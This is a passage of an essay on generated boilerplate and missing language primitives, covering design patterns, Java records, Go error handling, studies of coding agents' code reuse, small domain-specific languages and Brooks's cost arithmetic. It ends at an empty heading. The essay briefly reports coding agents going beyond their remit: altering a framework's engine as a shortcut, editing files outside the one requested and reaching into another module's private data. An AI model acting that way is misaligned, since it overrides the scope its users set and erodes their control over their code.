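People who write Djinnlang keep a short specification and never edit the code that a model generates from it. Most people who use coding agents keep the code, and much of it consists of routine lines that open connections, copy fields or pass on errors. Some programmers think those lines show that the language or framework lacks a feature, and that having a model write them makes people less likely to add it.

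Their argument has four steps:

1. If a fixed rule can turn a short text into a long piece of code, the short text already contains every decision the programmer made.
2. If people keep the long code, they have more to read and test, and a change to the rule means editing every copy.
3. A language or framework could accept the short text directly, as a primitive, and then nobody would need the long code.
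4. So code that people generate by rule in large amounts shows where a primitive is missing.

A firm might use a generator to write the code that handles records for fifty database tables, based on each table's column definitions. The programmers decided only on the columns, and the generator writes the same code fifty times with different names. If the programmers later want every save to record who made it, they may have to edit fifty files. With a library function that takes the column definitions as input, they would edit one file.

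The first step works only if the rule is fixed. A language model also turns "add up last month's unpaid invoices" into a longer program, but the request doesn't specify which date to use, so no primitive can replace the program until somebody makes that choice.

### Patterns that disappear in other languages

The argument long predates language models. In *Revenge of the Nerds* (2002), Paul Graham, who had built the online-shop company Viaweb in Lisp, wrote that a program's shape should "reflect only the problem it needs to solve". He saw any other regularity in the code as a sign of trouble. It often meant that the programmer was acting as a "human compiler", writing out by hand what a *macro* could have produced.

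A Lisp program consists of nested lists, which are also Lisp's ordinary way of storing data. One piece of a program can therefore take another piece apart and build new code from it, and a macro does this before the compiler runs. Suppose many parts of a program need a database connection. With a suitable macro, each part needs only this:

```
(with-database (db)
  (fetch-total db "unpaid"))
```

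The macro turns it into this:

```
(let ((db (connect)))
  (unwind-protect
      (fetch-total db "unpaid")
    (disconnect db)))
```

`unwind-protect` closes the connection even if the query fails, a case programmers easily forget to handle. A macro is a code generator, but nobody stores or edits its output. To log every connection, a programmer changes the macro and recompiles.

Graham had support from Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who looked at *design patterns*, standard ways of arranging code for recurring problems. A 1994 book had catalogued 23 of them. In slides that Durusau (2013), in *Design Patterns in Dynamic Programming*, dates to May 1996, Norvig found that 16 of the 23 became simpler or vanished in Lisp and Dylan, a related language. One of the 16 is Strategy, which lets a program switch between methods for the same job. To sort invoices by due date, Java programmers used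 to wrap the comparison in a class:

```
class ByDueDate implements Comparator<Invoice> {
    public int compare(Invoice a, Invoice b) {
        return a.due.compareTo(b.due);
    }
}
Collections.sort(invoices, new ByDueDate());
```

In a language where programmers can pass a function around like a number, the pattern shrinks to an argument. This is Python:

```
invoices.sort(key=lambda invoice: invoice.due)
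```

Java added functions of this kind in 2014, and the class became unnecessary there too.

Norvig's later talk *Lisp* lists which language features simplify which patterns. Of the 16 patterns, six are attributed to treating types as ordinary values, four and a half to treating functions as ordinary values, and only one and a half to macros. So most of the improvement came from features that other languages could adopt without becoming Lisp. People also often overstate the finding. Norvig claimed a simpler version for at least some uses of each pattern, and didn't measure how much time anybody saved.

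One of the seven remaining patterns, Adapter, connects two components that expect different interfaces. A language can make an adapter shorter, but somebody still has to say that one firm's `cust_no` is another firm's `clientId`.

Mark Dominus went further than Norvig in *Design patterns of 1972* (2006), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse. Dominus argues that patterns are signs of weakness in a language, and that the subroutine was once a pattern. Each time machine-language programmers used one, they had to write out the steps of saving the registers, jumping to the shared code and jumping back. Assembly macros later automated these steps, and then FORTRAN and Lisp hid them.

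C programmers likewise built "classes" by hand from data structures that held pointers to functions. C++ made classes part of the language, and its earliest compilers translated them into the C code that people had been writing. But Dominus notes that parts of the Linux kernel still used the handmade version more than twenty years after C++ began. A team may have good reasons to stay with a language that lacks a feature.

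Baumgartner, Läufer and Russo (1996), in *On the Interaction of Object-Oriented Design Patterns and Programming Languages*, argue more moderately that missing language constructs distort or overcomplicate some patterns. Petersen, in *The Signs of Trouble*, replies to Graham that patterns are mainly a way for people to communicate. A team can say "use a Strategy here" in Python as well as in Java, and still has to decide whether that suits the problem. This is a fair reason to keep the pattern names, but it doesn't justify having to write out the class.

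### Generators that gave way to language features

Java's *records* took over much of what generators had been doing. To hold a customer number and an amount, a careful Java programmer used to write a constructor, a method to read each value, and methods to compare, look up and print the result. Editors could generate these lines. Goetz (2020), in *JEP 384*, one of the proposals for records, points out that this helps the writer but not the reader, who must work out from dozens of lines that the class only carries data. (The proposal's own sample of such code has `=` in one place where it needs `==`. Java's compiler would catch that slip.)

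Oracle raises a problem that a compiler wouldn't catch. Say an editor generated this comparison for a `Payment` class:

```
public boolean equals(Object o) {
    return o instanceof Payment p
        && p.customer == customer && p.amount == amount;
}
```

A colleague later adds a `currency` field and forgets to regenerate the method. A payment of €800 now counts as equal to a payment of $800 from the same customer, and a program that removes duplicates may delete one of them. As a record, the whole class is a single line, and the compiler includes every field in the comparison:

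```
record Payment(int customer, int amount, String currency) {}
```

An early design note from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, calls boilerplate "just a symptom of a deeper problem": programmers had no way to say that a class was only its data. Declaring a class as a record says this and commits the class to a rule. According to OpenJDK's *Data Oriented Programming, Beyond Records* (2026), if a program takes a record apart and builds a new one from the same values, the two must be equal. Other parts of the language can rely on that rule for records, which they couldn't do for generated code.

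Records didn't remove all the generated code. Solita's *Reduce boilerplate in Java backends with records* (2020) notes that programmers who want a *builder*, an object that collects the values one at a time, still need a tool to generate its code.

Go, a language developed at Google, went through something similar. It originally had no way to write one function for several types of data, so programmers copied the function or used a tool that copied it for them:

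```
func MaxInt(a, b int) int          { if a > b { return a }; return b }
func MaxString(a, b string) string { if a > b { return a }; return b }
```

*Generics* let them write it once, with T standing for any type that has an order:

```
func Max[T cmp.Ordered](a, b T) T  { if a > b { return a }; return b }
```

Go gained generics in March 2022, more than twelve years after its public release. For part of that time, the lack of generics was the top complaint in surveys of Go users.

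### The argument against coding agents

The developer Boris Buyukliev applies the argument to language models in a blog post. According to *The Case Against LLM Code Generation as a Long-Term Strategy*, an article about the post, he thinks that current languages and frameworks force developers to write a lot of structural code that expresses no business logic, and that a model that writes this code is "a tool that aggravates the problem" because it removes the pressure to fix the cause. He would improve operating systems, standard libraries, languages and middleware (software that connects other programs) to eliminate each repetitive pattern once, for everybody.

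In *Boilerplate is a Solved Problem*, Ash Lea (2026) rejects the common concession that models are at least good for boilerplate. Lea lists older remedies: programs that write programs, templates, editors' refactoring commands, and sed, which edits text by rule. They are fast and do the same thing every time. Lea adds that copying somebody else's project and stripping it down also works, and lets the programmer credit the source.

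Lea and Buyukliev want different things, though. Lea's remedies mostly change who writes the repeated code and leave the copies in place. A project started from a template can have the same fifty files as one an agent wrote, and programmers would have just as many to edit later.

Itamar Turner-Trauring, posting as itamarst, imagines that coding agents had existed when programmers had to reserve and release memory by hand. Agents would have written that code, to the delight of enthusiasts, and perhaps nobody would have built languages with garbage collection. Programs would have remained longer than they are in those languages, and agents' occasional mistakes would have made them crash.

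The story is plausible, but history gives some reason to doubt it. Early Lisp had garbage collection decades before most programmers used a language that did, so inventing it didn't depend on mass frustration. Bun's port to Rust suggests that programmers still want a language that manages memory for them, even when agents can write the code.

Another explanation is that the industry has been so rich for thirty years that nobody needed better tools. In *The Lack of a Better Programming Toolset*, mikro2nd credits this idea to the programmer GeePaw Hill. Java's records and Go's generics both arrived during those thirty years, so wealth can't have removed the incentive altogether.

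### Which generated code the argument covers

| Generated code | Example | Does it suggest a missing primitive? |
|---|---|---|
| The same code in many places, which people keep and edit | comparison methods in Java classes | Usually |
| Output that nobody edits, from a short source that people keep | a parser made from a grammar | No, the source is already a small language |
| Code that does what a library function already does | a handwritten text filter | No, but perhaps the function is hard to find |
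| Code that settles choices the request left open | the invoice total | Not until somebody makes the choices |
| A rule that occurs once | a late fee | No |

A *parser* is the part of a program that works out the structure of a text, such as which numbers in a formula to multiply first. Since the 1970s, tools such as Yacc have turned a page of grammar rules into the long tables and code that make up a parser. Programmers correct the grammar and run the tool again, much as FORTRAN users corrected their source code and recompiled it. This satisfies the four-step argument, because the text people keep is the short grammar.

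Generators also help when no single language could supply the missing feature. With Google's Protocol Buffers, a programmer describes a message format once, and a tool writes matching code for Java, Go and Python. A new feature in Java wouldn't help the Python program that receives the message. In other cases, the generated code is long and would be tedious to write or read, but it runs faster. FFTW, a library for computing Fourier transforms, contains C code that another program wrote for particular input sizes, with the loops written out in full.

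Long code can also come from a writer who overlooked a primitive. In *LLMs and almost good code*, a programmer describes a model's solution for cleaning up some text in a web header. The code worked, and the programmer nearly shipped it before replacing it with a few existing library functions, which saved 15 lines, about 8% of the whole change. Someone counting generated lines would have had reason to think the language lacked something it already had.

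aartaka, in *LLMs, But Only Because Your Tech SUCKS*, stretches the argument to cover such cases, and says that people need models because documentation and interfaces are bad. One example is ffmpeg, a video tool with so many options that hardly anybody remembers them. That complaint is reasonable, but the remedy is a better manual or simpler commands, and a new language feature would do nothing for ffmpeg's users.

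### Why programmers take years to agree on a primitive

In Go, a function that can fail returns an error along with its result, and the caller checks it:

```
amount, err := readAmount(line)
if err != nil {
    return err
}
paid, err := readPaid(line)
if err != nil {
    return err
}
```

Six of these eight lines only pass an error on, and a fixed rule could write them, so this example fits the argument better than most. Griesemer (2025), in *On/No syntactic support for error handling*, describes what happened when the Go team tried to add the missing primitive.

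The team's 2018 design seemed too complicated. In 2019 it proposed a function named `try`, which drew almost 900 comments. One objection was that it hid where a function might stop. A line like this one has two exits in the middle:

```
return subtract(try(readAmount(line)), try(readPaid(line))), nil
```

In 2024 the team borrowed a question mark from Rust:

```
amount := readAmount(line) ?
paid := readPaid(line) ?
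```

In small informal studies, the vast majority of programmers correctly guessed what the proposed syntax meant. The proposal still failed to attract broad support, as had hundreds from the community, and in June 2025 the team stopped pursuing new syntax for error handling.

One of the many reasons Griesemer gives is that tools with language models can now write basic error checks, and Buyukliev might cite this as proof. But the 2018 and 2019 designs failed before such tools were in common use, and the main reason in 2025 was again the lack of agreement.

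Another of the reasons weakens the case for the primitive itself. A good error message says what went wrong:

```
if err != nil {
    return fmt.Errorf("line %d: bad amount: %w", n, err)
}
```

These lines contain a decision about what the user needs to know, and no rule could generate them from a shorter input. Bare checks look so alike partly because the programmer left that decision out. Griesemer admits that the team doesn't know how much of the complaint is about bare checks and how much is about the work of writing good ones.

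A primitive can also hide a detail that matters later. Programmers looking for a fault like to pause a program at the line that handles the error, and a question mark leaves no such line. Joel Spolsky made the general point that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning" (quoted in Willison, 2002, *Leaky abstractions*). He was talking about code generation tools, so this is no reason to prefer generated code to a primitive.

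*No Error Handling For You* (2025) replies to the Go team that the deeper fault is users' inability to extend the language. With macros, each team could have had its own `?` operator years ago. Go's designers would probably regard that as a disadvantage. In *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*, Balahan and Seroter (2026) argue that writing speed hardly matters now because people spend their effort on reviewing what agents write, and that reviewing is easier when all code follows the same plain, repetitive idioms. Both work for Google and are promoting Go, but their argument about reviewing is serious.

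Java's designers also considered readers but concluded the opposite, that a page of routine code hides mistakes. Size may explain some of the difference, since three lines are easier to check at a glance than thirty. But someone who has read `if err != nil` many times can still miss `if err == nil`, which makes the function stop when nothing has gone wrong.

Java's users wanted a short way to declare a data class, but they disagreed about what it should mean. OpenJDK's design note invents typical users, including "Algebraic Annie", who wants data that can't change, and "Boilerplate Billy", who wants an ordinary class with less typing and would resent any restriction. Records suit Annie better, so Billy may still need a code generator. OpenJDK's *JEP 359* first formally proposed records in April 2019, and they became final in March 2021, according to Java Evolved's *Records for data classes*.

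Most primitives don't need a new language. A programmer can turn repeated lines into a function in an afternoon, and Turner-Trauring says that better tooling sometimes just takes thinking about the problem. But a programmer who writes the function too early, after seeing only two copies, may guess wrong about the third. Joshi and Fowler (2025), in *Conversation: LLMs and Building Abstractions*, think that people discover good abstractions by writing concrete code and noticing what stays the same and what varies.

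### When is a primitive cheaper than copies?

Suppose a firm needs the same routine in fifty places and will change it four times. Writing a copy takes an hour, and each change takes half an hour per copy. A primitive takes 60 hours to design, plus 0.1 hours for each use and 2 hours for each change. These numbers and all those below are illustrative.

- Copies: 50 × 1 + 50 × 4 × 0.5 = 150 hours
- Primitive: 60 + 50 × 0.1 + 4 × 2 = 73 hours

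Now suppose a model cuts the time for writing a copy to 0.05 hours and for changing one to 0.1. Fifty copies then take 22.5 hours. More generally, if D is the design time, c the time to write a copy and e the time to change one, the primitive is cheaper when the number of uses exceeds

(D + 8) / (c + 4e − 0.1).

| | Copies by hand | Copies by a model | Model also cuts design to 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
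| Fifty copies | 150 hours | 22.5 hours | 22.5 hours |
| Primitive with fifty uses | 73 hours | 73 hours | 23 hours |
| Primitive is cheaper above about | 23 uses | 194 uses | 51 uses |

So a model that only writes copies makes primitives much harder to justify, but most of that effect disappears if the model also helps to design them. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* describes using a model to help design a domain-specific language, a small language for one kind of problem. Such a language usually comes with a checker, which an agent can use to correct its mistakes. Ten hours may be realistic for a team's own library, but not for a feature of Java or Go, where reaching agreement takes much of the time.

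The calculation leaves out missed copies. If each change misses one copy in fifty, and each miss takes five hours to find and repair, fifty copies take another 20 hours. The thresholds in the last two columns then drop to about 91 and 24 uses, and the second is close to the threshold for copying by hand. The calculation also leaves out reading and testing, which favour the primitive, and the chance of designing the wrong primitive, which favours copies. If the firm throws away every second 60-hour design, the middle threshold rises to about 366.

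How much the reading matters may depend on who does it. In *Does code quality still matter* (2026), Seemann argues that programmers' rules about good code grew out of the limits of human thinking, and may not apply to code that models maintain. Perhaps a model can keep track of fifty copies when a person can't. But a missed copy causes harm whether a person or a model maintains the code. If the website and the reminder email calculate the late fee from different versions of the routine, the customer sees two different amounts.

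Primitives are much easier to justify when many firms share them. If a language feature took 100,000 hours to design and everything else stayed as in the middle column, it would save time overall after roughly 286,000 uses, and Java programmers have surely written far more data classes than that. But the language's designers do the work, while the savings are spread over thousands of firms. If somebody else designed and maintained the primitive, our firm's fifty uses would take only 5 hours. That would save 145 hours compared with making the copies by hand, but only 17.5 hours compared with having a model make them. Buyukliev's worry about lost pressure is reasonable on these numbers, because a firm that would save only 17.5 hours has little reason to join a discussion with 900 comments.

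## What happens to libraries and languages when code is cheap to generate?

If a coding agent can write fifty copies of a routine in an afternoon, programmers have less reason to turn it into a library function. Orchard (2026), in *On the Role and Design of Software Interfaces in the LLM context*, fears that this will entrench badly designed interfaces, the points where one piece of software connects to another. A programmer who keeps struggling with a clumsy interface may eventually improve it. A model may instead write extra code to work around the problem, then do the same on the next task.

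Two Haskell programmers discussed a similar worry on a mailing list in July 2026. Harendra Kumar had argued that programmers who can't keep a large program in their heads tend to build better abstractions because they fear not understanding their own code later. Jeltsch (2026) asked whether that incentive would survive once a model kept track of the program for them. Kumar (2026) agreed that the incentives were unfavourable and added that models are bad at building abstractions and even at reusing code. Kumar still thought a responsible programmer could maintain the abstractions and let a model fill in the details.

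The opposite prediction is that models will lead to more abstractions by making them easier to build. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarises an article in which Matteo Vaccari says that parsers and test runners for small languages used to take a lot of work to write and maintain, and that AI makes this easy. In the earlier calculation, most of the advantage of copying disappeared when the model also helped with design.

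Studies of individual projects tend to support the first prediction, though the clearest results come from 2025 models. The evidence for the second is mostly reports by people who designed the abstractions. There is very little data on what has happened to libraries that many firms share.

### Do agents reuse existing code?

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's contributions to crewAI, a Python project, using 617 pull requests. A model represented each function as a list of numbers, so that functions doing similar things got similar lists even if their wording differed. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any function already in the project. A pull request that adds `sum_open_invoices` to a project that already has `total_unpaid` should score close to 1. The average score was 0.29 for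 agents and 0.15 for people.

Part of this gap may exist because the score keeps only the closest match, so a pull request with ten new functions has ten chances of a high score. The paper also doesn't explain how it scored pull requests that added no functions. If those pull requests counted as zero, agents might have a higher average simply because they add functions more often.

In a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests, people deleted 25.5 lines per changed file and agents deleted 16.6, but the paper doesn't mark that difference as statistically significant. Reviewers' comments showed less anger and disgust towards agents' work than towards people's. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers overlook the duplication, but reviewers could also have noticed it and asked politely for changes.

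*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) covers newer agents, with pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026. Farrag used a program to search 92,042 review comments on agents' work for the names of existing code outside the proposed change. About 6.5% of the comments named such code. In one, the reviewer pointed out that an existing function was the more common choice for a job the agent was documenting. The odds of a comment naming such code rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in a project's number of code files, and people's pull requests showed a similar pattern. Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people.

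This is some evidence against a large difference in reuse, but it depends on reviewers noticing duplicates. Also, developers who know the project submit many of the agents' pull requests and may correct the code first.

In *The Modular Imperative*, Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin (2025) studied *modularity*, the division of a program into parts that people can change separately. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to edit a to-do list program of about 100 lines, and ran each request twice. One request concerned a single file, but in one run the model changed all four. Another asked for a new module to count to-dos by status. The model wrote a clean module, but in one run that module read another module's private variables instead of calling the functions provided. The program worked, but it could break if somebody later changed how the other module stored its data.

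The model could limit the scope of its edits when told to. One request had led it to change several files. Adding "Respect modularity" helped slightly, and adding an instruction to implement only what the user had asked for produced a tidy change to one file. The model also kept its edits to the appropriate parts of the code when the project included a specification in Rubric, a small language for describing a program's structure and what its parts may do.

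Rubric helped less with a new program. Without it, the model wrote a blog dashboard as a single file of 586 lines. With Rubric, it used separate files and wrote about four times as much code, which added no functionality and still had hidden dependencies. The researchers then had the model move both versions to React, a framework for web pages. The single file moved without problems, but the modular version developed several bugs, one of which took five more prompts to fix.

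Two runs per edit are too few to show how common these mistakes are. Graciolli also works for Midspiral, whose website hosts Rubric. Much stronger models have come out since, and the experiment's code is public, so somebody could easily repeat the experiment on one of those models.

Breaking a design rule matters mainly if it causes problems later. *Design Rules for LLM-Generated Code* (Lawrence, 2025) describes a case study designed to examine whether bugs were associated with violations of design rules. An agent added three rounds of increasingly complex features to a social media application, and a person classified and fixed the bugs. Such a study can trace how a particular violation leads to a bug, but a single application can't show how often that happens.

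### How a small language helps a model

Rubric is a domain-specific language. Suppose the firm with the unpaid invoices has one for reminders, and the owner asks an agent to email customers three days after an invoice falls due, unless they dispute it. The agent writes:

```
remind customer by email
    when   issued reaches 3 days
    unless disputed
```

The language's checker rejects the second line:

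```
Line 2: "issued" is a date, not a number of days.
Use "age" (days since issue) or "overdue" (days since the due date).
```

The agent replaces `issued` with `overdue`, and the checker accepts the rule. In Python, a similar mistake, such as `invoice.issued >= 3`, would cause an error only when that line ran, and the message would be about comparing a `datetime.date` with an `int`. The small language also leaves the agent fewer choices. For example, if the language has no way to open a database connection, the agent can't open one badly.

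The checker would also have accepted `age`, and customers would then have received reminders three days after the firm issued the invoice. But the owner might notice the mistake, because there are only three lines to read.

*DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* gives the example of Tickloom, a framework for programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers. In one test, Bob writes a value through one server, and Alice then writes another through a second server whose clock is behind. The system keeps the value with the latest timestamp, so a reader sees Bob's value even though Alice wrote last.

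In ordinary Java, the test contains dozens of incidental decisions, such as when to advance the simulated clock and how to encode the text. In Tickloom's test language, it specifies little more than the servers, the clocks, who connects where and what each person writes or reads. If a model writes an action without first choosing a client, the test doesn't compile. The framework also fixes how threads, timing and messages work, so the model doesn't have to work these out for each program.

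Tickloom's language is written inside Java, so the Java compiler does much of the checking. InfoQ's *Your Next DSL Author Is a Language Model* recommends this approach and calls it "Typed Domain Grounding". The designer doesn't have to write a separate checker, and programmers can keep their usual tools.

The most familiar successes, SQL and the diagram language PlantUML, are weak evidence that models can write new languages well, because models saw a great deal of both in training. The kUML project, which builds a competing diagram tool for use with models, attributes PlantUML's success to "luck, not design" for this reason. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* limits its claim to languages small enough to teach with a few examples, and warns that designing and maintaining one takes real effort. It argues mainly from worked examples. A better test would give a model the same tasks in Java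 and in a new small language, and count wrong results as well as programs that fail to compile.

### Dividing a program into concepts

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks models' trouble with large programs reveals faults in how people structure those programs. Blogging applications usually group their code around things such as users and articles. Marking an article as a favourite involves both, and on the website Essence of Software, Jackson asks where the code for it should go. One application split it between the two, so a programmer changing how favourites work would have to edit both parts.

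Jackson would instead give favourites their own *concept*, a module that serves one purpose for the user and never refers to another concept. Separate rules called *synchronizations* connect the concepts. One such rule might require the program to delete an article's comments when somebody deletes the article. A model can then write or change one concept without seeing the rest of the program.

Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, tested this on the server side of Conduit, a blogging application that programmers have built over a hundred times to compare web technologies. They wrote one version by hand and had a model generate another. The model wrote almost all of the concepts correctly at the first attempt. The synchronizations took more tries, and the standard tests didn't reveal that the one allowing only a comment's author to delete it was missing.

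One bug shows what the structure is good for. If somebody tried to register with an unacceptable password, the program refused, but a second attempt with a good password failed as well, because the name was already taken. Meng and Jackson looked up which synchronizations had run during the failed request and gave only those to the model. It worked out that the program created the user before checking the password. In simplified form, the repair was:

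```
Before
  when  somebody asks to register
  then  create the user

After
  when  somebody asks to register
  then  check the password

  when  somebody asks to register and the password is valid
  then  create the user

  when  the password is not valid
  then  report the problem
```

The model changed one rule and added two. The rules for creating a profile and logging the new user in stayed as they were.

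The drawback is that a single request can trigger many small rules, which makes it harder to see at a glance everything that will happen. Meng and Jackson hadn't yet compared their version systematically with the others, but they found that all three existing versions they looked at broke their own design rules. For instance, one part of a program read the database when it was supposed to leave that to another part, so blurred boundaries aren't unique to programs written by models.

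Jackson's group has since taught the method to MIT students, who completed about 80 individual and 20 team projects with it in autumn 2025. In *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026), generating a concept cost less than 9 cents when the model received only the documents it needed, and more than $3 with a commercial agent. Twenty concepts at $3 each would cost $60, much less than a day of a programmer's time, so the saving matters most to students and to people who generate a lot of code.

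Some agents also altered the framework's engine as a shortcut. The course staff could easily spot these alterations, because students were supposed to change only two folders, and found none that were justified. The course had no comparison group and was taught by people who developed the method, so the paper shows that students can build substantial programs this way, but not that the programs are better.

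The students reused ready-made concepts for logging in and uploading files. Meng and Jackson imagine catalogues of concepts that experts have reviewed or even proved correct, so that programmers would mostly write the synchronizations between them. A model could help write these too. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes a model that proposes how concepts should be coordinated and corrects its proposal when a verifier returns counterexamples. Shared components would become more important in that kind of programming.

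### Are developers using fewer libraries?

*The LISP curse, now coming to your ecosystem!* (Zöller, 2026) predicts that code generation will lead to fewer shared libraries. According to the old idea of the "Lisp curse", Lisp has few libraries because its programmers could build what they needed so easily that they seldom bothered with other people's code. If Java programmers can generate a solution in twenty minutes, fewer will use a library and report its faults. Fewer will also publish their own code, since maintaining a library for strangers is the hard part. With fewer libraries to choose from, even more people would generate their own solutions.

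Zöller doesn't give figures for any of this. Downloads would be a poor measure, because automated systems and agents may download the same package many times. It would be better to compare how many outside libraries similar new projects depend on before and after their developers began using agents.

In *LLMs as a primary user of APIs and SDKs*, Pisani (2026) reports an influx of issues and pull requests that people wrote with AI, which suggests a different problem for maintainers. Pisani works on the Python library for Sentry, a service that records errors in running programs. The team also wrote instructions that let an agent adapt the library's setup to each customer's project, which older setup programs couldn't do. In this case, models make a library easier to adopt. But an agent could replace a small date-formatting library much more easily than Sentry's, which connects programs to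 a service that a page of code can't replace.

A team that replaces a library with generated code has to maintain that code and find its bugs, whereas other users of an existing date library have probably already found the problems with leap years. An essay on the website of htmx, a library for web pages, argues that when code is easy to generate, understanding it becomes harder, because nobody learns how it works by writing it. Jeremy Morrell, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests a compromise in which developers maintain a solid core and users have models write extensions.

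### Do models hold back new languages?

Models may also favour already popular libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models consistently chose well-established libraries over fast-growing alternatives. They also strongly preferred Python, even for tasks it was poorly suited to. Willison has written about choosing stable, popular libraries because models have been trained on many examples of them.

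*How a New DSL May Survive in the Era of LLMs* (Cotton, 2026) describes how a language's popularity could reinforce itself. Models write popular languages well, so people generate more code in them, and later models train on that code. Popular languages also have better checkers, which help agents correct their mistakes.

This should matter most when the user has no preference. In the Bun and Copilot ports, people chose Rust and the agents wrote it. A new language can also come with its own instructions. Cotton built demonstration programs in Web Pipe, an experimental language for web applications, by giving an agent a single file of guidance. Web Pipe had the advantage of including pieces of SQL and JavaScript, which models already know. But a model also wrote specifications in Djinnlang, which was too new to have many examples. Current models can therefore write in at least some languages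 they have hardly seen. A user who asks for "a website" will probably still get one in a language that was popular before the model was trained.

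## How much of software engineering is writing code?

A model that writes code saves an engineer only the time that writing code used to take. Engineers also find out what users need, design systems, test them, review colleagues' work and fix what breaks. If those activities take up most of the week, generating code instantly would make the whole job only somewhat faster, unless agents can do the other activities too.

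### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of building software into two kinds. Frederick Brooks was a computer scientist who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. *Essential* difficulties come from the software itself. In any language, somebody has to decide what data the program keeps, how the pieces relate and what should happen in each case. *Accidental* difficulties come from expressing those decisions for a machine. In the invoice program, choosing between the issue date and the due date is essential, and choosing a register for the running total is accidental. (Brooks (1995), in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, explained that "accidental" was Aristotle's word for something incidental and had nothing to do with chance.)

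Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part is hard. Programs are complex for their size because programmers merge similar parts, leaving only parts that differ. Programs have to follow arbitrary rules that other systems and institutions impose. Users keep asking for changes. And no single drawing shows a program's structure the way a floor plan shows a building's. Brooks thought the hardest part was "deciding precisely what to build", because clients usually don't know which questions they need to answer.

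Brooks predicted that no single development would by itself make programming ten times more productive within a decade.

### What faster coding can save

The prediction rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and 30 of them go on writing code. If that becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 hours, the project takes 73, and the team finishes 1.37 times as fast. If the code costs no time at all, the project takes 70 hours, which is 1.43 times as fast. In general, if writing code is a share p of the work and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

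1 / (1 − p + p/k)

times faster. For a tenfold gain, the 100 hours have to shrink to 10. The other work can then take no more than 10 hours, so coding must have taken at least 90, even if it is now free.

| Share of work that is coding | Where the share comes from | Coding ten times faster | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | lowest figure in studies of developers' time | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 17% | Brooks's rule for planning a project | 1.18 | 1.20 |
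| 30% | the example above | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | Brooks's upper guess in 1995 for all accidental work | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 61% | highest figure in studies of developers' time | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| 90% | needed for a tenfold gain | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Brooks credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If that gain came from removing work, the languages removed at least 80 of every 100 hours, so most of the work in the early 1950s was accidental.

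The computer scientist David Harel objected to Brooks by imagining the same essay written in 1952, just before those gains arrived. Brooks replied that nobody in 1952 could have claimed that accidental difficulties were a small part of the work. By 1995 he thought they were half of the work or less, but called this only an opinion about "a question of fact". Harel's example still shows that an estimate of this share from one period can't be assumed to hold in a later one.

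### How engineers spend their time

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 paper that summarised earlier research on how much time developers spend coding. The figures ranged from 9% to 61% across studies, and the paper's own data from 6,000 developers at Microsoft were consistent with that range. The range is probably so wide because the studies defined coding differently and the developers had different jobs. If someone reads a function for an hour and then spends two minutes changing two lines, the time spent coding could be recorded as about an hour or as two minutes.

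The time spent coding also differs from Brooks's accidental share. A programmer writing the loop over the invoices may only then notice that some are partly paid, and deciding what to do about them is essential work. A meeting about which version of a library to install is mostly accidental work, though nobody writes code in it. Brooks put bug fixing partly in each category, since some bugs are slips in the code and others are cases nobody thought of.

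### Does the argument apply to agents?

In *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett (2026), a web developer, applies Brooks's argument to language models. By Brooks's rule, five-sixths of a project's time is spent on things other than coding, so a project would be only 1.2 times as fast if coding took no time. Bennett suspects that in many mature fields, even removing every remaining accidental difficulty wouldn't double productivity, partly because older tools have already removed so many. The web framework Rails, for example, could generate an application's skeleton twenty years ago.

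Bennett also quotes an example from the head of Tailscale, a networking company. Claude writes code in 3 minutes that would have taken a person 30, but a colleague still needs five hours to review it. The change takes 303 minutes instead of 330, a gain of about 9%.

This reasoning limits a tool that only writes code. Agents now also test, review and draft designs, as those that ported Bun and built OpenAI's product did. Brooks's rule gave a third of a project to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing, so a 12-week project would change as follows:

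| What becomes ten times faster | Planning | Coding | Testing | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | none |
| Coding | 4 | 0.2 | 6 | 10.2 | 1.18 times |
| Coding and testing | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 times |
| All three | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 10 times |

Essential work, as Brooks defines it, does not have to be done by people. A difficulty is essential if it would exist whatever tools the programmer used, and some essential work is tedious rather than intellectually hard. An agent can do tedious work such as reading another company's 300-page guide to its payment interface and following every arbitrary rule in it. Brooks also recommended quick prototypes for tackling the essential part, and agents greatly reduce the effort of building them.

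Bennett anticipates the reply that newer models and teams of reviewing agents have overcome the old limits. He answers that people have announced the revolutionary model many times, wrongly each time, so there is little reason to believe them now. That record is a reason to distrust the announcements, but it doesn't show what a new model can do. He has better evidence from early 2026, when Cloudflare used agents to rebuild the web framework Next.js and review the result. The first public version couldn't run the framework's basic default application. The team had brought over the old tests feature by feature and had left out some that covered rare but dangerous failures.

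In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) wrote in November that agents had become much better at the details of code review, and that having a person look over every line was increasingly a waste of time. Paxton would have agents do the review and a colleague read their report, mainly to check that the change was worth making. In the Tailscale example, if review took half an hour instead of five hours, the whole change would take 33 minutes, a tenfold gain. Paxton offers this as an opinion from practice, without measurements.

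### What the trials found

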